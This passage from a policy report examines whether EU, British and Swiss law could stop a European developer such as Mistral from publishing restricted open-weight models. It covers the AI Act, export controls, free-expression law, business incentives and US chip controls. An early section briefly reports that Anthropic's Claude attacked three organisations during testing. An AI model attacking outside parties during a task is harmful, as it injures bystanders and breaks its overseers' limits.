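An order after the first release could still prevent the next one. The Commission could require the developer to strengthen its testing before publishing again, and fine it for refusing. The Act is therefore better suited to preventing a sustained haven than a one-off release.

### The Commission's first cases

The Commission has so far shown little sign that it would move fast enough. Its first known cases concern the breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, and similar incidents that summer in which Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations during testing. The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October.

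On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that they could begin in December or slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had requested information and was assessing the replies. Even if the investigations began in December, about five months would have passed since OpenAI's disclosure.

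The Act exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports objections from lawyers who doubt that the Act covers what happened in these tests. The people who spoke to Bloomberg said that the incidents might still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. This dispute matters less for open weights, because a company that publishes a model commercially has placed it on the market and can no longer rely on the exemption.

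Both cases also concern companies that can change or switch off their models, so the Commission loses little by waiting. The Commission does not appear to have blocked or recalled any model, and it took no public action after the release of Large 4, despite Mistral's own warning about misuse. It may have raised concerns with Mistral privately, or concluded that Large 4 added little to the danger from existing Chinese models. Neither explanation would show how it would respond to a model stronger than any already available for download.

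### Power to intervene, but no duty to ask first

People who think the Act already lets Brussels stop a dangerous release can point to the emergency order and the duty to mitigate systemic risks. That duty is part of the law, and the Commission can judge whether a provider has met it, so a company could not escape it by setting its own criteria so loosely that every model passed. If the Commission's experts removed a model's safeguards in an afternoon and found it could then attack a power grid, the provider would struggle to defend its decision to publish.

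The opposing view is that the Act regulates how a company decides whether to release a model but leaves the decision to the company. No official has to approve a model before release. The company chooses its criteria, commissions most of the tests and writes the report. The Commission can lawfully step in only if it finds a breach or a serious systemic risk, and for open weights it would need to act in the few weeks between the model's completion and its publication.

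Both descriptions are accurate, but the second better describes what would happen by default. If a developer tested a covered model carefully, documented its reasoning and concluded that the risk was acceptable, it could publish the model unless the Commission had contrary evidence ready. The Commission would be in a much stronger position if it began evaluating the model during training, when it received the notification. It would then have months instead of weeks, but it would need enough skilled staff and computing power to use that time.

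An informal solution is more likely than a court case. Mistral would need the AI Office's goodwill for later releases in the EU, so it might well agree if the Office asked for a month's delay. A developer that planned only one release, or had little business in Europe, would have less to lose by ignoring the request.

A European developer would not break EU law merely by publishing a model that the United States and China had agreed to withhold, and the Commission could not fine it for undermining their agreement. The Commission could lower the AI Act's compute threshold for systemic risk, but that would only extend the duties in Article 55 to more developers. The EU would have to pass a new law to prohibit the publication of models above a fixed level of capability.

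A release limit could still influence how the Commission applied the Act. If American and Chinese tests showed that models above the threshold could cause serious harm, the Commission could cite the results as evidence of systemic risk, and a developer would find it harder to argue that the risk was acceptable. But the two governments would have to share their tests. If they announced a threshold without explaining the danger, the Commission would have very little to use against a developer that had done its own testing.

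## European export controls, free expression, and the position of Britain and Switzerland

Apart from the AI Act, export control is the law most likely to stop a European developer from publishing a model. No European control list appears to name AI model weights, so developers in the EU, Britain and Switzerland can usually publish them without a licence. A government that wanted to stop a release could require one fairly quickly. Free-expression law would probably restrict how it did so, but would not rule it out.

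### How EU export law treats a download

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) controls dual-use items, goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Anyone who exports an item listed in its Annex I needs a licence from a national authority. Exporting includes making software or technology available electronically to people outside the EU, so a company in Paris that posts weights for anyone to download is exporting them.

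Whether the company needs a licence depends first on whether the list covers its model. Kolja Brockmann of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI explains that a model could count as either software or technology. Most software controls cover programs "specially designed or modified" to develop, produce or use another listed item. Technology controls cover information "required" for a listed item to reach its controlled performance. A model trained to guide missiles might meet these tests, but a general-purpose model usually would not.

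The closest existing entry in Annex I covers software specially designed to create, control or deliver "intrusion software", which defeats a computer's protections to extract data or change how programs run. Mistral designed Large 4 for general use, so the entry would be hard to apply to that model even if it can write attack code. The version that Mistral is preparing for penetration testing comes closer to fitting the entry.

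Listed software and technology are exempt once they are "in the public domain", meaning that anyone can obtain and share them. *Commission Recommendation (EU) 2021/1700* (2021), the European Commission's non-binding guidance for researchers, limits this exemption to what is already public, so publishing a listed model for the first time without a licence could be illegal. Researchers who later reuse the material are not responsible for the original violation. If the EU listed covered models, it could therefore act against the first publisher but would have trouble using the same law against people who shared copies.

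A licence for open publication would also be hard to obtain, because an individual licence names one recipient and a global licence names particular recipients or countries, while an open release is available to everyone. Adding covered weights to the control list would come close to banning their publication, although the developer could still sell them to approved foreign customers.

### Powers over unlisted models

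Governments can also require licences for items not in Annex I. The table lists the most relevant powers. The European Commission's *Information on measures adopted by Member States* (2026) is the source for the national ones.

| Power | Dangers it covers | Use against a general-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 of the EU regulation | Chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, missiles, and military use in countries under an arms embargo | Possible with evidence of such a use |
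| Article 5 of the EU regulation | Covert surveillance used for repression or serious abuses | Unlikely, because the model is not specially designed for surveillance |
| National lists under Article 9 | Threats to public security, including terrorism, and to human rights | Possible once a government lists the model |
| Finland's law on unlisted items | Uses that significantly endanger public or national security | Possible without listing the model |
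| Section 6 of Germany's foreign trade law | Dangers to security, public order or foreign relations in an individual case | Possible by an order to one developer |

Cyberattacks are the danger most likely to prompt a release limit, but neither Article 4 nor Article 5 covers cyberattacks in general. A government worried about biological weapons could try Article 4, which applies when an authority tells an exporter that an item "may be intended" for use in connection with such weapons. That wording fits a shipment to a suspicious buyer better than a release to the whole world, and the developer could object that the authority had not identified anyone with such an intention. The developer could not rely on the public-domain exemption, because the Commission's guidance limits it to listed items.

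Sixteen of the 27 member states, including parts of Belgium, have made Article 4 stricter by requiring a licence as soon as an exporter has grounds to suspect one of the prohibited uses. France and Germany are not among them.

National lists are a more promising route for a government that wants to stop a release. The Commission's survey found that 19 member states had additional controls, or powers to impose them, for public security or human rights. The entries reproduced in the survey cover items such as quantum computers and chipmaking equipment, and none mentions model weights. The survey refers to some other lists, including Sweden's, without reproducing them. The EU's own list last changed on 20 November 2026, and the additions described in AEB's *Check your material master* (2026) are mainly hardware, materials and information-security software.

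France could act quickly. A minister signed its order on quantum technology and advanced electronics on 2 February 2024, and the official gazette published it eight days later. A similar order could require a licence for covered weights without a new act of parliament. Lester (2026) explains in *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* that once the Commission has published a national list, other member states may apply it to their own exports but do not have to.

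Mistral might respond by publishing from a subsidiary in a member state that had not copied the French control. France has not extended its controls on transfers within the EU, so sending the file there would be easier than exporting it. But the regulation defines the exporter as whoever decides to make the software available abroad. If Mistral's managers made that decision in Paris, French authorities could argue that their control still applied.

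### How long an EU-wide control would take

The Commission can amend Annex I itself, but the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, has two months to object. For the 2025 update, the Commission sent the documents to both institutions on 5 June and consulted national experts a week later (European Commission, 2025). It adopted the update on 8 September, and the new list took effect on 15 November. The formal process took just over five months, but the member states had already agreed on most of the substance before it began.

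Reaching that agreement could take much longer. Annex I mainly follows decisions by multilateral groups, including the Wassenaar Arrangement, which covers conventional arms and dual-use technology. Any member of the Arrangement can block a decision, and its members include the United States and Russia but not China. In 2025 the EU bypassed the need for unanimous approval in the multilateral groups by adding controls that its own members supported, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*.

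Covered weights could follow the same route if the member states wanted it. The regulation's preamble requires changes to Annex I to conform to international commitments that the EU or its members have accepted. An agreement between the United States and China would not be such a commitment, so a developer could challenge a control that rested on it alone. The Commission would be safer relying on a joint decision by the member states.

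Broader reform is possible but would take longer. In July 2026 the Commission opened a 12-week consultation on whether the regulation remains fit for purpose, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026). SIPRI favours clearer guidance and new entries for specific sensitive uses, such as facial recognition. Brockmann warns that controlling every transfer of widely applicable models would seriously disrupt AI development and trade. A high release threshold would avoid much of that disruption because it would affect few models.

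### Whether publishing weights is protected expression

A developer that could not get a licence might argue that the government had violated its freedom of expression. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to "receive and impart information and ideas" across borders, and it binds every EU country, Britain and Switzerland. Any restriction must have a basis in law, serve one of the article's listed aims, such as national security or preventing crime, and be necessary in a democratic society.

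The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects expression in Article 11 and scientific research in Article 13. Under Article 52, limits on these rights must be proportionate. To decide this, a court asks whether the measure can achieve its purpose, whether a milder one would work as well, and whether the harm to the developer and the public outweighs the benefit. Article 13 would help a university more than a company, though a company that publishes research could also invoke it.

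No European court appears to have decided whether model weights are expression. The nearest cases are American and concern source code. inno3's *Articulation of export control regulations (FR/EU/USA/CH)* (2026) recounts how federal courts treated encryption code as speech in *Bernstein* (1999) and *Junger* (2000), after which the government eased export controls on published encryption. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes that any attempt to block publication of code must pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test.

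That conclusion goes too far even for the United States. The appeals court in *Bernstein* withdrew its opinion when it agreed to rehear the case. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld a ban on posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the government could regulate what the code does. Weights also resemble ordinary speech less than source code does, because programmers read code to exchange ideas, but hardly anyone can read billions of trained numbers. In 2024 the American law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued that there is no general constitutional right to distribute weights.

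A better argument for a European developer is that weights give people a means of finding and sharing information, even if nobody reads the weights themselves. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 10 protects the means of transmitting and receiving information as well as its content, and it applied the article to a company with a commercial purpose. Researchers need weights to study how a model works, and the public uses models to find and produce information. A publication ban would also be a prior restraint, which the Court examines with particular care because it keeps material from the public before anyone can judge its value. The developer could add that the state should punish those who misuse the model instead of withholding it from everyone.

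The government could reply that it was restricting a dangerous tool without restricting debate, since the developer could still publish papers, explain its methods, criticise the ban and sell access to the model. Punishing an attacker would not bring the weights back under control. The Court usually gives governments considerable discretion over national security. If tests had shown that a model could carry out a serious attack, the government would probably win.

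A European government's case for blocking a release would be weaker if similar models were already available. In 1991 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on British injunctions against newspapers that wanted to print material from *Spycatcher*, the memoir of a former intelligence officer. It accepted the injunctions for the period before the book was published in the United States, but not afterwards, when the contents were no longer secret. By analogy, a government could most easily justify blocking the first covered model. Once someone had published a comparable one, a ban would do little good and would be much harder to defend.

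The government would also need its own evidence of danger. Good relations with the United States and China are not among the aims listed in Article 10, so an agreement between them would not by itself justify a ban. But even a developer with a strong case could wait years for a judgment, and unless a court suspended the ban, the model would probably be obsolete by then.

### Britain

Britain does not apply the AI Act and does not appear to have passed an equivalent. Its export controls grew out of EU law and still exempt listed software that is in the public domain. Baker McKenzie's *EU and UK update their respective dual-use export control lists* reports that both have recently updated their lists for emerging technologies, but Britain does not seem to have listed general-purpose model weights. *NTE 2021/12* (2021), a notice from the ECJU, Britain's export licensing authority, confirms that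 the EU export control regulation applies directly in Northern Ireland, so a developer in Belfast would have to follow any EU control on weights.

In the rest of Britain, ministers could impose a control by order. Under section 8 of the Export Control Act 2002, an order may restrict making information generally available to the public only if the restriction is necessary and goes no further than necessary. The minister decides what is necessary, but a developer could ask a court to review that decision, and could also rely on Article 10 through the Human Rights Act.

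The government has other national security powers. Azman (2025) warns in *Owning the Code, Losing Control* that secrecy rules and investment screening can limit what owners do with AI of military significance. Investment screening applies when someone acquires a company or an asset, so it would affect a foreign developer buying a British laboratory more than a British laboratory releasing model weights. Google DeepMind, Britain's largest frontier laboratory, has an American parent company that would have to obey an American release limit wherever its researchers worked.

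### Switzerland and Apertus

Switzerland is also outside the AI Act. In February 2025 its government, the Federal Council, decided to regulate AI mainly sector by sector and to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights. The convention does not prohibit open weights. Swiss export lists follow the same multilateral groups as the EU's, so they too are unlikely to cover a general-purpose model. In an emergency, the constitution allows the Federal Council to protect the country's security or interests by issuing temporary ordinances without waiting for parliament.

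Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, developed Switzerland's public model, Apertus, with the national supercomputing centre. They released it in September 2025 under a permissive licence. They trained the larger, 70-billion-parameter version on about 15 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb used earlier, that took 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6.3×10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about a sixteenth of the threshold reported for China's draft export rules.

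Apertus is therefore far too small to be a covered model. The Swiss government could influence a successor without export law, because it funds the universities and sets their strategic objectives. The universities could appeal to the Swiss constitution's guarantee of academic freedom, but that would not oblige the government to pay for a larger training run.

The developers also designed Apertus to meet the AI Act's transparency rules. British and Swiss developers have good reason to follow these rules, because the Act applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market. For a systemic-risk model, a provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative there, even if the weights are open. A British or Swiss provider could exclude EU users in its licence, as Meta did with some Llama models, but it would lose a large nearby market, and copies would still reach the EU from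 elsewhere.

### Moving an unreleased model to Europe

A developer in the United States or China might hope to avoid a release limit by moving to London or Zurich. Under American law, sending controlled software abroad is an export even when the recipient is the company's own subsidiary. The United States currently has no general licensing rule for model weights, though it briefly had one. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a control on closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. It exempted published weights because officials judged that their benefits "currently outweigh the risks" (quoted in *The Open-Weight Paradox*).

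The Trump administration told officials in May 2025 not to enforce the rule. According to inno3, it still exists on paper, and the government could reactivate it with a policy statement. Cremean (2026) argues in *AI Export Controls* that the main American export-control statute already authorises controls on commercial AI. Existing controls on technical information might also be relevant. Just Security, an American publication on national security law, says frontier models can probably generate information covered by arms and dual-use controls, but that does not settle whether the controls cover the weights themselves.

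An American developer has little reason to move abroad now, because it can publish its weights at home. Only a release limit would give it one, and by then the US government would probably have restricted transfers of unreleased weights too, perhaps as quickly as it acted against Anthropic in June 2026. The developer would also have a weaker free-speech argument for privately transferring weights to a subsidiary than for publishing them, so it might do better to challenge the release limit in an American court.

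Staff could move more easily than weights. Sharing general knowledge of how to train a model with people in western Europe usually requires no export licence. But the United States can restrict some work by "US persons", who include citizens and permanent residents wherever they live. In October 2022 it barred them from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, and some left their jobs there. The law ties such controls mainly to weapons and to foreign military or intelligence services. Applying them to an American engineer at a civilian laboratory in Paris would require a very broad reading of the existing law, or a new law. An engineer who took an employer's weights could face prosecution for stealing trade secrets.

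Chinese law leaves less room for either kind of move. China's catalogue of restricted technologies applies to transfers through trade, investment and technical cooperation, so a company may need permission to send listed AI methods to its own European subsidiary. inno3 points out that China's 2020 export control law and its 2024 dual-use regulations contain no general exemption for published or open-source software. The regulations can also cover some products made abroad with Chinese technology. The automatic licences in the October 2026 draft would not help, because Beijing could not grant them to covered models and still honour a release limit. Beijing has already investigated startups after they moved abroad.

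A developer that lawfully moved its weights abroad before the limit took effect would be in a stronger position than one that left later. American or Chinese controls might still apply to the file, but enforcing them would depend on whether the company kept staff, property or customers in the country it had left. A team that left after the limit took effect would probably bring its experience but no covered model. If it had to train one with 10^26 FLOP, this would take about 13 months at 16-bit precision on a cluster like the one behind Mistral Large 4, giving the United States and China time to respond.

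## Whether a European company would want to release a restricted model

European law mostly leaves the decision to publish with the developer, so a European haven for open-weight models would also need a developer that expects to gain from publishing. Mistral currently does, because giving models away helps it sell services around them and win customers who want control over how they run AI. A release limit would increase demand for such models, but it would also make them more profitable to sell privately. Mistral would probably sell a restricted model to customers, including copies they could run themselves, before it considered releasing one publicly.

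### How free weights earn money

A large model is expensive to run even if it is free to download. KIberblick reports that the standard version of Mistral Large 4 needs eight of Nvidia's B300 chips. Assuming a rent of $5 per chip per hour, the chips would cost about $29,000 a month. Mistral charges $0.70 per million tokens sent to the model and $2.10 per million tokens received. A company that sends 10 billion tokens a month and receives 1 billion would pay Mistral about $9,100. It would have to use the model more than three times as much before renting its own chips became cheaper, so smaller customers have good reason to pay for hosting.

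Mistral's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) says most of the company's customers run its models in their own data centres and clouds. Mistral can sell them services that larger customers often want, including extra capacity for busy periods, a choice between European and American servers, and a service tier with guaranteed uptime.

Mistral also sells customisation through its Forge service, which gives customers the training environment the company used for Large 4 so that they can adapt models to their own work. Publishing the weights doesn't give away that environment or the training data. Finally, Mistral rents out computing power. Microsoft agreed in July to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's European infrastructure, according to Landauro and Howcroft in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*.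 That income doesn't depend on whether Mistral publishes its next model.

Johan Bergqvist, Mistral's chief financial officer, said in September that the company was on track for $1 billion in annual recurring revenue by the end of 2026. Annual recurring revenue projects current contracts over a full year, so actual revenue for 2026 will be lower. Sacra's *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI* has an older figure of about $400 million.

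Mistral has more than 125 business customers, including Airbus, ASML and HSBC. Even if they supplied the whole $1 billion, they would pay an average of at most about $8 million each. A business with so few large contracts has to consider carefully what those customers would think of a controversial release.

### What Mistral gives away, and on what terms

Mistral offers its models under a mixture of licence terms, despite its reputation for openness. The table draws on *What Mistral AI builds* (a guide from the Iranian website rgb.ir), KIberblick's account of the Large 4 licence, and Mistral's *Modified MIT License* (2025).

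| Models | Terms | Who needs Mistral's permission |
|---|---|---|
| Large 3, Small 4, Ministral 3 | Apache 2.0, a standard permissive licence | Nobody |
| Models under the 2025 modified MIT licence | Free except for large companies | Companies with monthly revenue above $20 million |
| Large 4 | Free except for companies that sell hosted models | Hosting and cloud companies, for any commercial use |
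| Voxtral TTS, a speech model | Non-commercial use only | Any commercial user |
| Codestral, Embed, Moderation | No published weights | Everyone |

Mistral calls the Large 4 licence the Ecosystem Open-Weight License. It lets anyone use, modify, retrain and share the model, including for profit, except companies that run a "model as a service" business, directly or through an affiliate. In such a business, outsiders reach a model over the internet and substantially control its inputs, settings or training data. A company can still build Large 4 into a product with fixed functions, but KIberblick points out that the licence doesn't define how much freedom users can have before the product counts as hosting.

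This exception reduces the revenue Mistral loses by publishing a model. Airbus can download Large 4 without paying, but a rival cloud company cannot legally undercut Mistral by selling access to it. The exception has no revenue threshold, so it covers small hosts too.

The terms for Mistral's largest model have become stricter. Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025, then stopped recommending it two days after publishing Large 4. A stronger successor could have even stricter terms. But a licence doesn't stop someone who is willing to break it, so a release limit aimed at hackers would apply equally to Large 3 and Large 4.

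### How a release limit could raise the reward

Large 4 has strong free competitors. The day after Mistral released it, KIberblick reported that Moonshot planned to publish a better coding model by 4 November. Prices also reflect this competition. Nolan reports that the Large 4 preview cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability. Mistral had cut its prices by about half by the time it published the weights.

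Under a release limit, Moonshot could not publish a covered model. If Mistral published one, it might be the strongest model in the world that companies could run on their own servers. Bank and hospital managers who now choose between Mistral and several free Chinese models would have one obvious choice, and Mistral could charge more for hosting and customisation.

The size of this advantage would depend on how far the model exceeded the limit. If the threshold were 90 on the scale used earlier, a European model that scored 91 would offer customers little they could not get free elsewhere. One that scored 110 would be much more valuable, but would also alarm the US and Chinese governments much more.

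Fear of losing access to AI models already helps Mistral sell its own. Pierre Stock, its vice-president of science, told Nolan that "business continuity" was the most common request from customers in finance, manufacturing and healthcare. In June, Anthropic's customers lost access to two models for nearly three weeks. Stock also warned that Chinese open models might become subject to export controls, and a release limit would restrict the strongest of them.

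The opportunity extends beyond Europe. Bergqvist said Mistral was growing particularly in Asia and North America. *‘Getting control where we can’* (Gerut, 2026) quotes Timothée Lacroix, the company's chief technology officer, as saying that customers elsewhere see a European company as "more neutral". A government in Asia that distrusted both Washington and Beijing might pay well for a model that neither could withdraw.

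### How a release limit could lower the reward

Those customers want a copy they control, but it doesn't have to be public. Mistral could give the weights to paying customers under contract, and they could keep running the model even if they lost contact with Mistral. Mistral has long sold commercial licences for models whose public licences forbid commercial use. A private copy would satisfy most of the demand for continuity. Selling one might not breach the release limit, which would restrict publication but not necessarily private sales.

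Today, Mistral would find it hard to charge high prices for a private model because customers can download a comparable one for free. A release limit would remove that alternative for the strongest models, so Mistral could charge for every copy. Publishing would still attract developers who try a model, build tools for it and later persuade their employers to buy services, but they would have to bring in enough business to make up for the customers who stopped paying. If customers worth a fifth of Mistral's revenue switched to the free copy, and the same share of new business went unpaid, Mistral would need 25 percent more business to earn as much as before. If the share were half, it would need twice as much business.

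Customers can leak private copies. In January 2024 an employee of one of Mistral's early customers posted an unreleased model online, as Arthur Mensch confirmed. If Mistral supplied a covered model to 125 companies, a leak could create a haven that relied on hosted copies, even if Mistral never decided to publish the model.

Customers might also fear being caught in a dispute with the United States or China. HSBC does business in both countries. Booz Allen, whose favourable test results Mistral quoted when it released Large 4, depends heavily on US government contracts. Such companies might welcome a private copy of the model but avoid a supplier that had openly defied Washington. Another difficulty is that anyone can download Mistral's permissively licensed models, including readers in Iran, to whom the rgb.ir guide recommends them. If someone in a sanctioned country used a published covered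 model to carry out an attack, Mistral would have no customer records to show that it had been careful.

Investors would worry about the same risks. Bergqvist said a stock market listing was an option for Mistral, though the company had no discussions under way. A company preparing to sell shares has to describe its main legal and political risks to buyers, and a dispute with the United States and China would be hard to present as minor.

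Legal liability is a smaller deterrent. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, so it will not cover Large 4 but could cover its successor. It treats software as a product and lets individuals claim for death, injury, damage to property or loss of personal data caused by a defect. A licence cannot exclude these claims. But companies cannot claim under the directive, and an individual harmed by a cyberattack would have to show that the model was defective, not just that a criminal used it.

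The AI Act's fines would not be decisive either. If Mistral's annual turnover reached $1 billion (about €860 million), the maximum fine would be about €26 million. Losing four average customers would cost Mistral about as much every year, so it has more to fear from its customers' reaction than from a fine.

### Developers that closed their strongest models

Several developers have already decided that their best models are worth more if kept closed. Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max in 2025 while it published those of many smaller Qwen models. The German company Black Forest Labs sells access to its best image generators and publishes the weights of weaker ones.

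Meta changed its release policy most sharply. It had published its Llama models for years, but in July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing the weights. It later published a model called Muse Spark Open, so it didn't abandon open weights altogether.

These companies closed their best models while competitors were still giving strong ones away, so competition evidently does not force a developer to publish everything. A release limit would also reduce that competition. Mistral has more reason to stay open, though. Alibaba has a large cloud business and Meta has billions of users, so neither needs openness to find customers. Many customers choose Mistral because it is open, and its closed models would have to compete directly with better ones from Anthropic and OpenAI.

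Mistral itself has switched between open and restricted releases. It became known for open models in 2023, then sold its first Large model only as a service in February 2024. That July it published the weights of the next Large model, but under a research licence. Mistral's *Model weights* shows that people could once download Codestral, its coding model, though not for commercial production. Current versions have no public weights. Mistral also kept Medium 3 closed in May 2025, and did not return to a fully permissive licence for its largest model until Large 3.

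By then DeepSeek and other Chinese developers had made strong free models common. The timing suggests that Mistral opens its best models when customers can easily get free alternatives, and closes them when it thinks it can charge. A handful of releases cannot prove this, since new investment and a growing hosting business could also explain its return to openness. But if competition was the main reason, a release limit would remove that competition for the models the two powers would most want Mistral to withhold.

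### What Mistral did before releasing Large 4

Mistral showed in October that it would wait a few weeks before publishing Large 4 while security companies and government agencies tested it. *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 27 October as the planned release date.

Most of the changes Mistral announced were commercial. Stanciuc reports that testers from governments and businesses wanted more control over how long the model thinks, so Mistral added two faster modes and made the slowest one more efficient. The share of malicious cyber requests the model refused rose only from 95 to 97 percent. Mistral has not said whether any tester advised against publication.

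The preview also worked as marketing. Some of the security companies that tested the model praised it in the release announcement, and some customers were already using it to look for weaknesses in their own software. A company that uses a trial to attract buyers as well as to find dangers has a reason not to look too hard for grounds to cancel the release.

Mistral delayed publication, but it announced the date before the outside tests had begun, kept to it within two days, and published despite its own warning that the model could make attacks easier. OpenAI, by contrast, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra a week before the preview. Mistral has shown that it will postpone publication and, with Codestral and Medium 3, that it will withhold weights for profit, but it has not yet shown that it would withhold a model for safety.

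Large 4 was not a hard test of Mistral's willingness to release a restricted model, because attackers could already download comparable Chinese models. Mistral has said it is "committed to building the world's most capable models and releasing them openly". Reversing that commitment would embarrass the company, but it could cite new risks, as Meta did. It could also keep publishing models just below the threshold and still call itself open.

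### Public and academic developers

Public developers have no sales to lose and publish for other reasons. University researchers build their reputations when others use and cite their work, and other scientists cannot properly check a model that stays private. Governments often pay for public models so that local companies and schools can use them, or to support languages that commercial developers neglect. The Swiss universities behind Apertus also published its training data and code, which would make little commercial sense for Mistral.

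These motives favour openness in general more than the release of a dangerous model. A consortium that wants a model to support Romanian or Basque doesn't need it to have world-leading cyberattack capabilities. If the consortium did build a covered model, its researchers could give vetted scientists access and still publish papers about it. They would also need the funding body's approval for their next project, and a minister could find it harder to excuse a scandal caused by releasing the model than a delay in releasing it.

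BLOOM, a multilingual model from 2022, shows the strength and the limits of public development. More than a thousand researchers took part in the BigScience project, which trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer. They published the weights under a licence that forbade various harmful uses, but they could not enforce it on private computers. BigScience was a temporary collaboration and did not go on to produce a series of ever larger models.

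### One release or many

A one-off release mainly requires a developer that values immediate attention more than its later reputation. A small company could release a restricted model to attract investors or a buyer who cared more about its talent than about the dispute. A company close to bankruptcy would have little left to lose, and a public consortium might publish its model just before its funding ended. Fines, lawsuits and lost contracts would come after the publicity, and by then some of these developers would no longer exist.

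Mistral is unlikely to take that kind of risk, because a dispute could endanger its €3 billion in new investment, its long contracts and its plans for years of construction. It might still publish a covered model if the limit looked weak and most of its customers approved. This would be most likely if the United States and China had only announced voluntary restraint.

Europe could remain a haven for these models only if a business could pay for each new one. Training Large 4 for 60 days took about 5.5 million chip-hours, which would cost about $27 million at the earlier rent of $5 an hour. If the computing used in Mistral's training runs grew 3.2-fold a year, the rate implied by its plans for 2030, a run three years later would cost about $900 million at the same price per operation. Chips will get cheaper, but experiments, failed runs and salaries would add to the total.

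Hosting, customisation and computing contracts might cover that if Mistral kept growing quickly. But each free model would compete with the next one, because customers satisfied with their copy would not need to pay for an upgrade. Rising training costs would increase the pressure to charge for the strongest models.

Governments could change this calculation by paying for open models through research grants or large purchases that required publication. Without such support, continued European releases would depend on customers valuing public weights much more than private copies. Some customers would, because a private licence can expire and a supplier can refuse to renew it. These customers are more likely to be foreign governments and small developers than the large companies that provide most of Mistral's income.

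## What the United States could do by withholding chips

European developers train their largest models on chips from American companies. Mistral used Nvidia chips for Large 3 and Large 4, as did the Swiss universities for Apertus, and the Finnish developers of Poro used a supercomputer with AMD chips. Each generation of models needs more computing power than the last, so the US government could try to end a European haven by refusing to let European developers buy more chips. The threat would be serious for a company like Mistral if it came before publication, but it would do little to stop a developer that already had enough chips and planned to release only one model.

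### How far Europe depends on American chips

Nvidia's chips provide more than 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Google and Amazon supply much of the rest, and Huawei has a small but growing share. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, whoever designs it.

The United States also has most of the chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the AI computing power added since 2022 went there and about 10 percent went to China, which leaves 18 percent for everyone else. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, published with the fictional scenario of that name, puts Europe's share of computing power at roughly 5 percent, about the same as China's. It puts China's share at about 11 percent when measured by electricity use, because Chinese chips need more electricity for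 the same work. Epoch AI's newer estimate of China's share of computing power is twice as high as the forecast's. More importantly, China makes some of its own AI chips, and Europe has no equivalent of Huawei.

Taken together, Europe's chips are already enough to train a covered model. Europe 2031 expects European AI data centres to reach about 2 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026. A 90-day training run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 16,000 chips, which would use about 42 megawatts, or 2 percent of that capacity. But the chips belong to many owners, including American cloud companies, and most are already in use. If the United States stopped chip sales to Mistral alone, Mistral could try to rent chips from another European owner, so an effective cut-off would have to cover rentals too.

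### How a cut-off would work in law

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls. It requires licences for advanced AI chips going to China and some other countries under rules introduced in 2022 and 2023. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extended the requirement to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Buyers in the EU, Britain and Switzerland generally need no licence.

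The November rule also formally rescinded most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on closed model weights. Washington would need a new rule to restore that control, which inno3's now outdated account describes as still existing on paper.

BIS kept the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, which matters more for Europe. Under this rule, American law covers a chip shipped directly from Taiwan to France, because the factory that made it used American technology. The version BIS kept applies to chips going anywhere in the world, so the United States already claims authority over chips sent to Europe and would only have to add a licence requirement. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden White House, says in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working* that nobody can remove American technology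 from the supply chain for advanced chips. If he is right, the rule could cover advanced chips from any designer.

BIS could impose the requirement in several ways, and it has used each of them elsewhere.

| Tool | Effect on a European developer | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| Letter to a supplier | Nvidia would need a licence to sell to it | Nvidia's H20 chip for China, April 2025 |
| Entity List | Every supplier would need a licence to send it goods, software or technology under US jurisdiction | Huawei, 2019 |
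| Country-wide licensing | Every buyer in the country would be affected | Five more countries, November 2026 |
| Control on a particular use | Suppliers would need a licence if they knew the buyer would train covered models for publication | Data centres serving Chinese companies, November 2026 |
| Conditions on a licence | It could buy chips if it promised not to publish | Nvidia's H200 chip for China, January 2026 |

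A letter would be the quickest and least public method. Adding a company to the Entity List, a register of foreign companies and people that Washington considers a threat to its security or foreign policy, would do more damage. A listing can cover software updates and spare parts as well as new chips, and it serves as a warning to other companies to stay away. In July 2023 the Commerce Department listed spyware companies in Greece, Hungary and Ireland for trafficking in tools used to break into computers. A company that published a model with strong hacking abilities would be a much more controversial target, but officials could make a similar argument.

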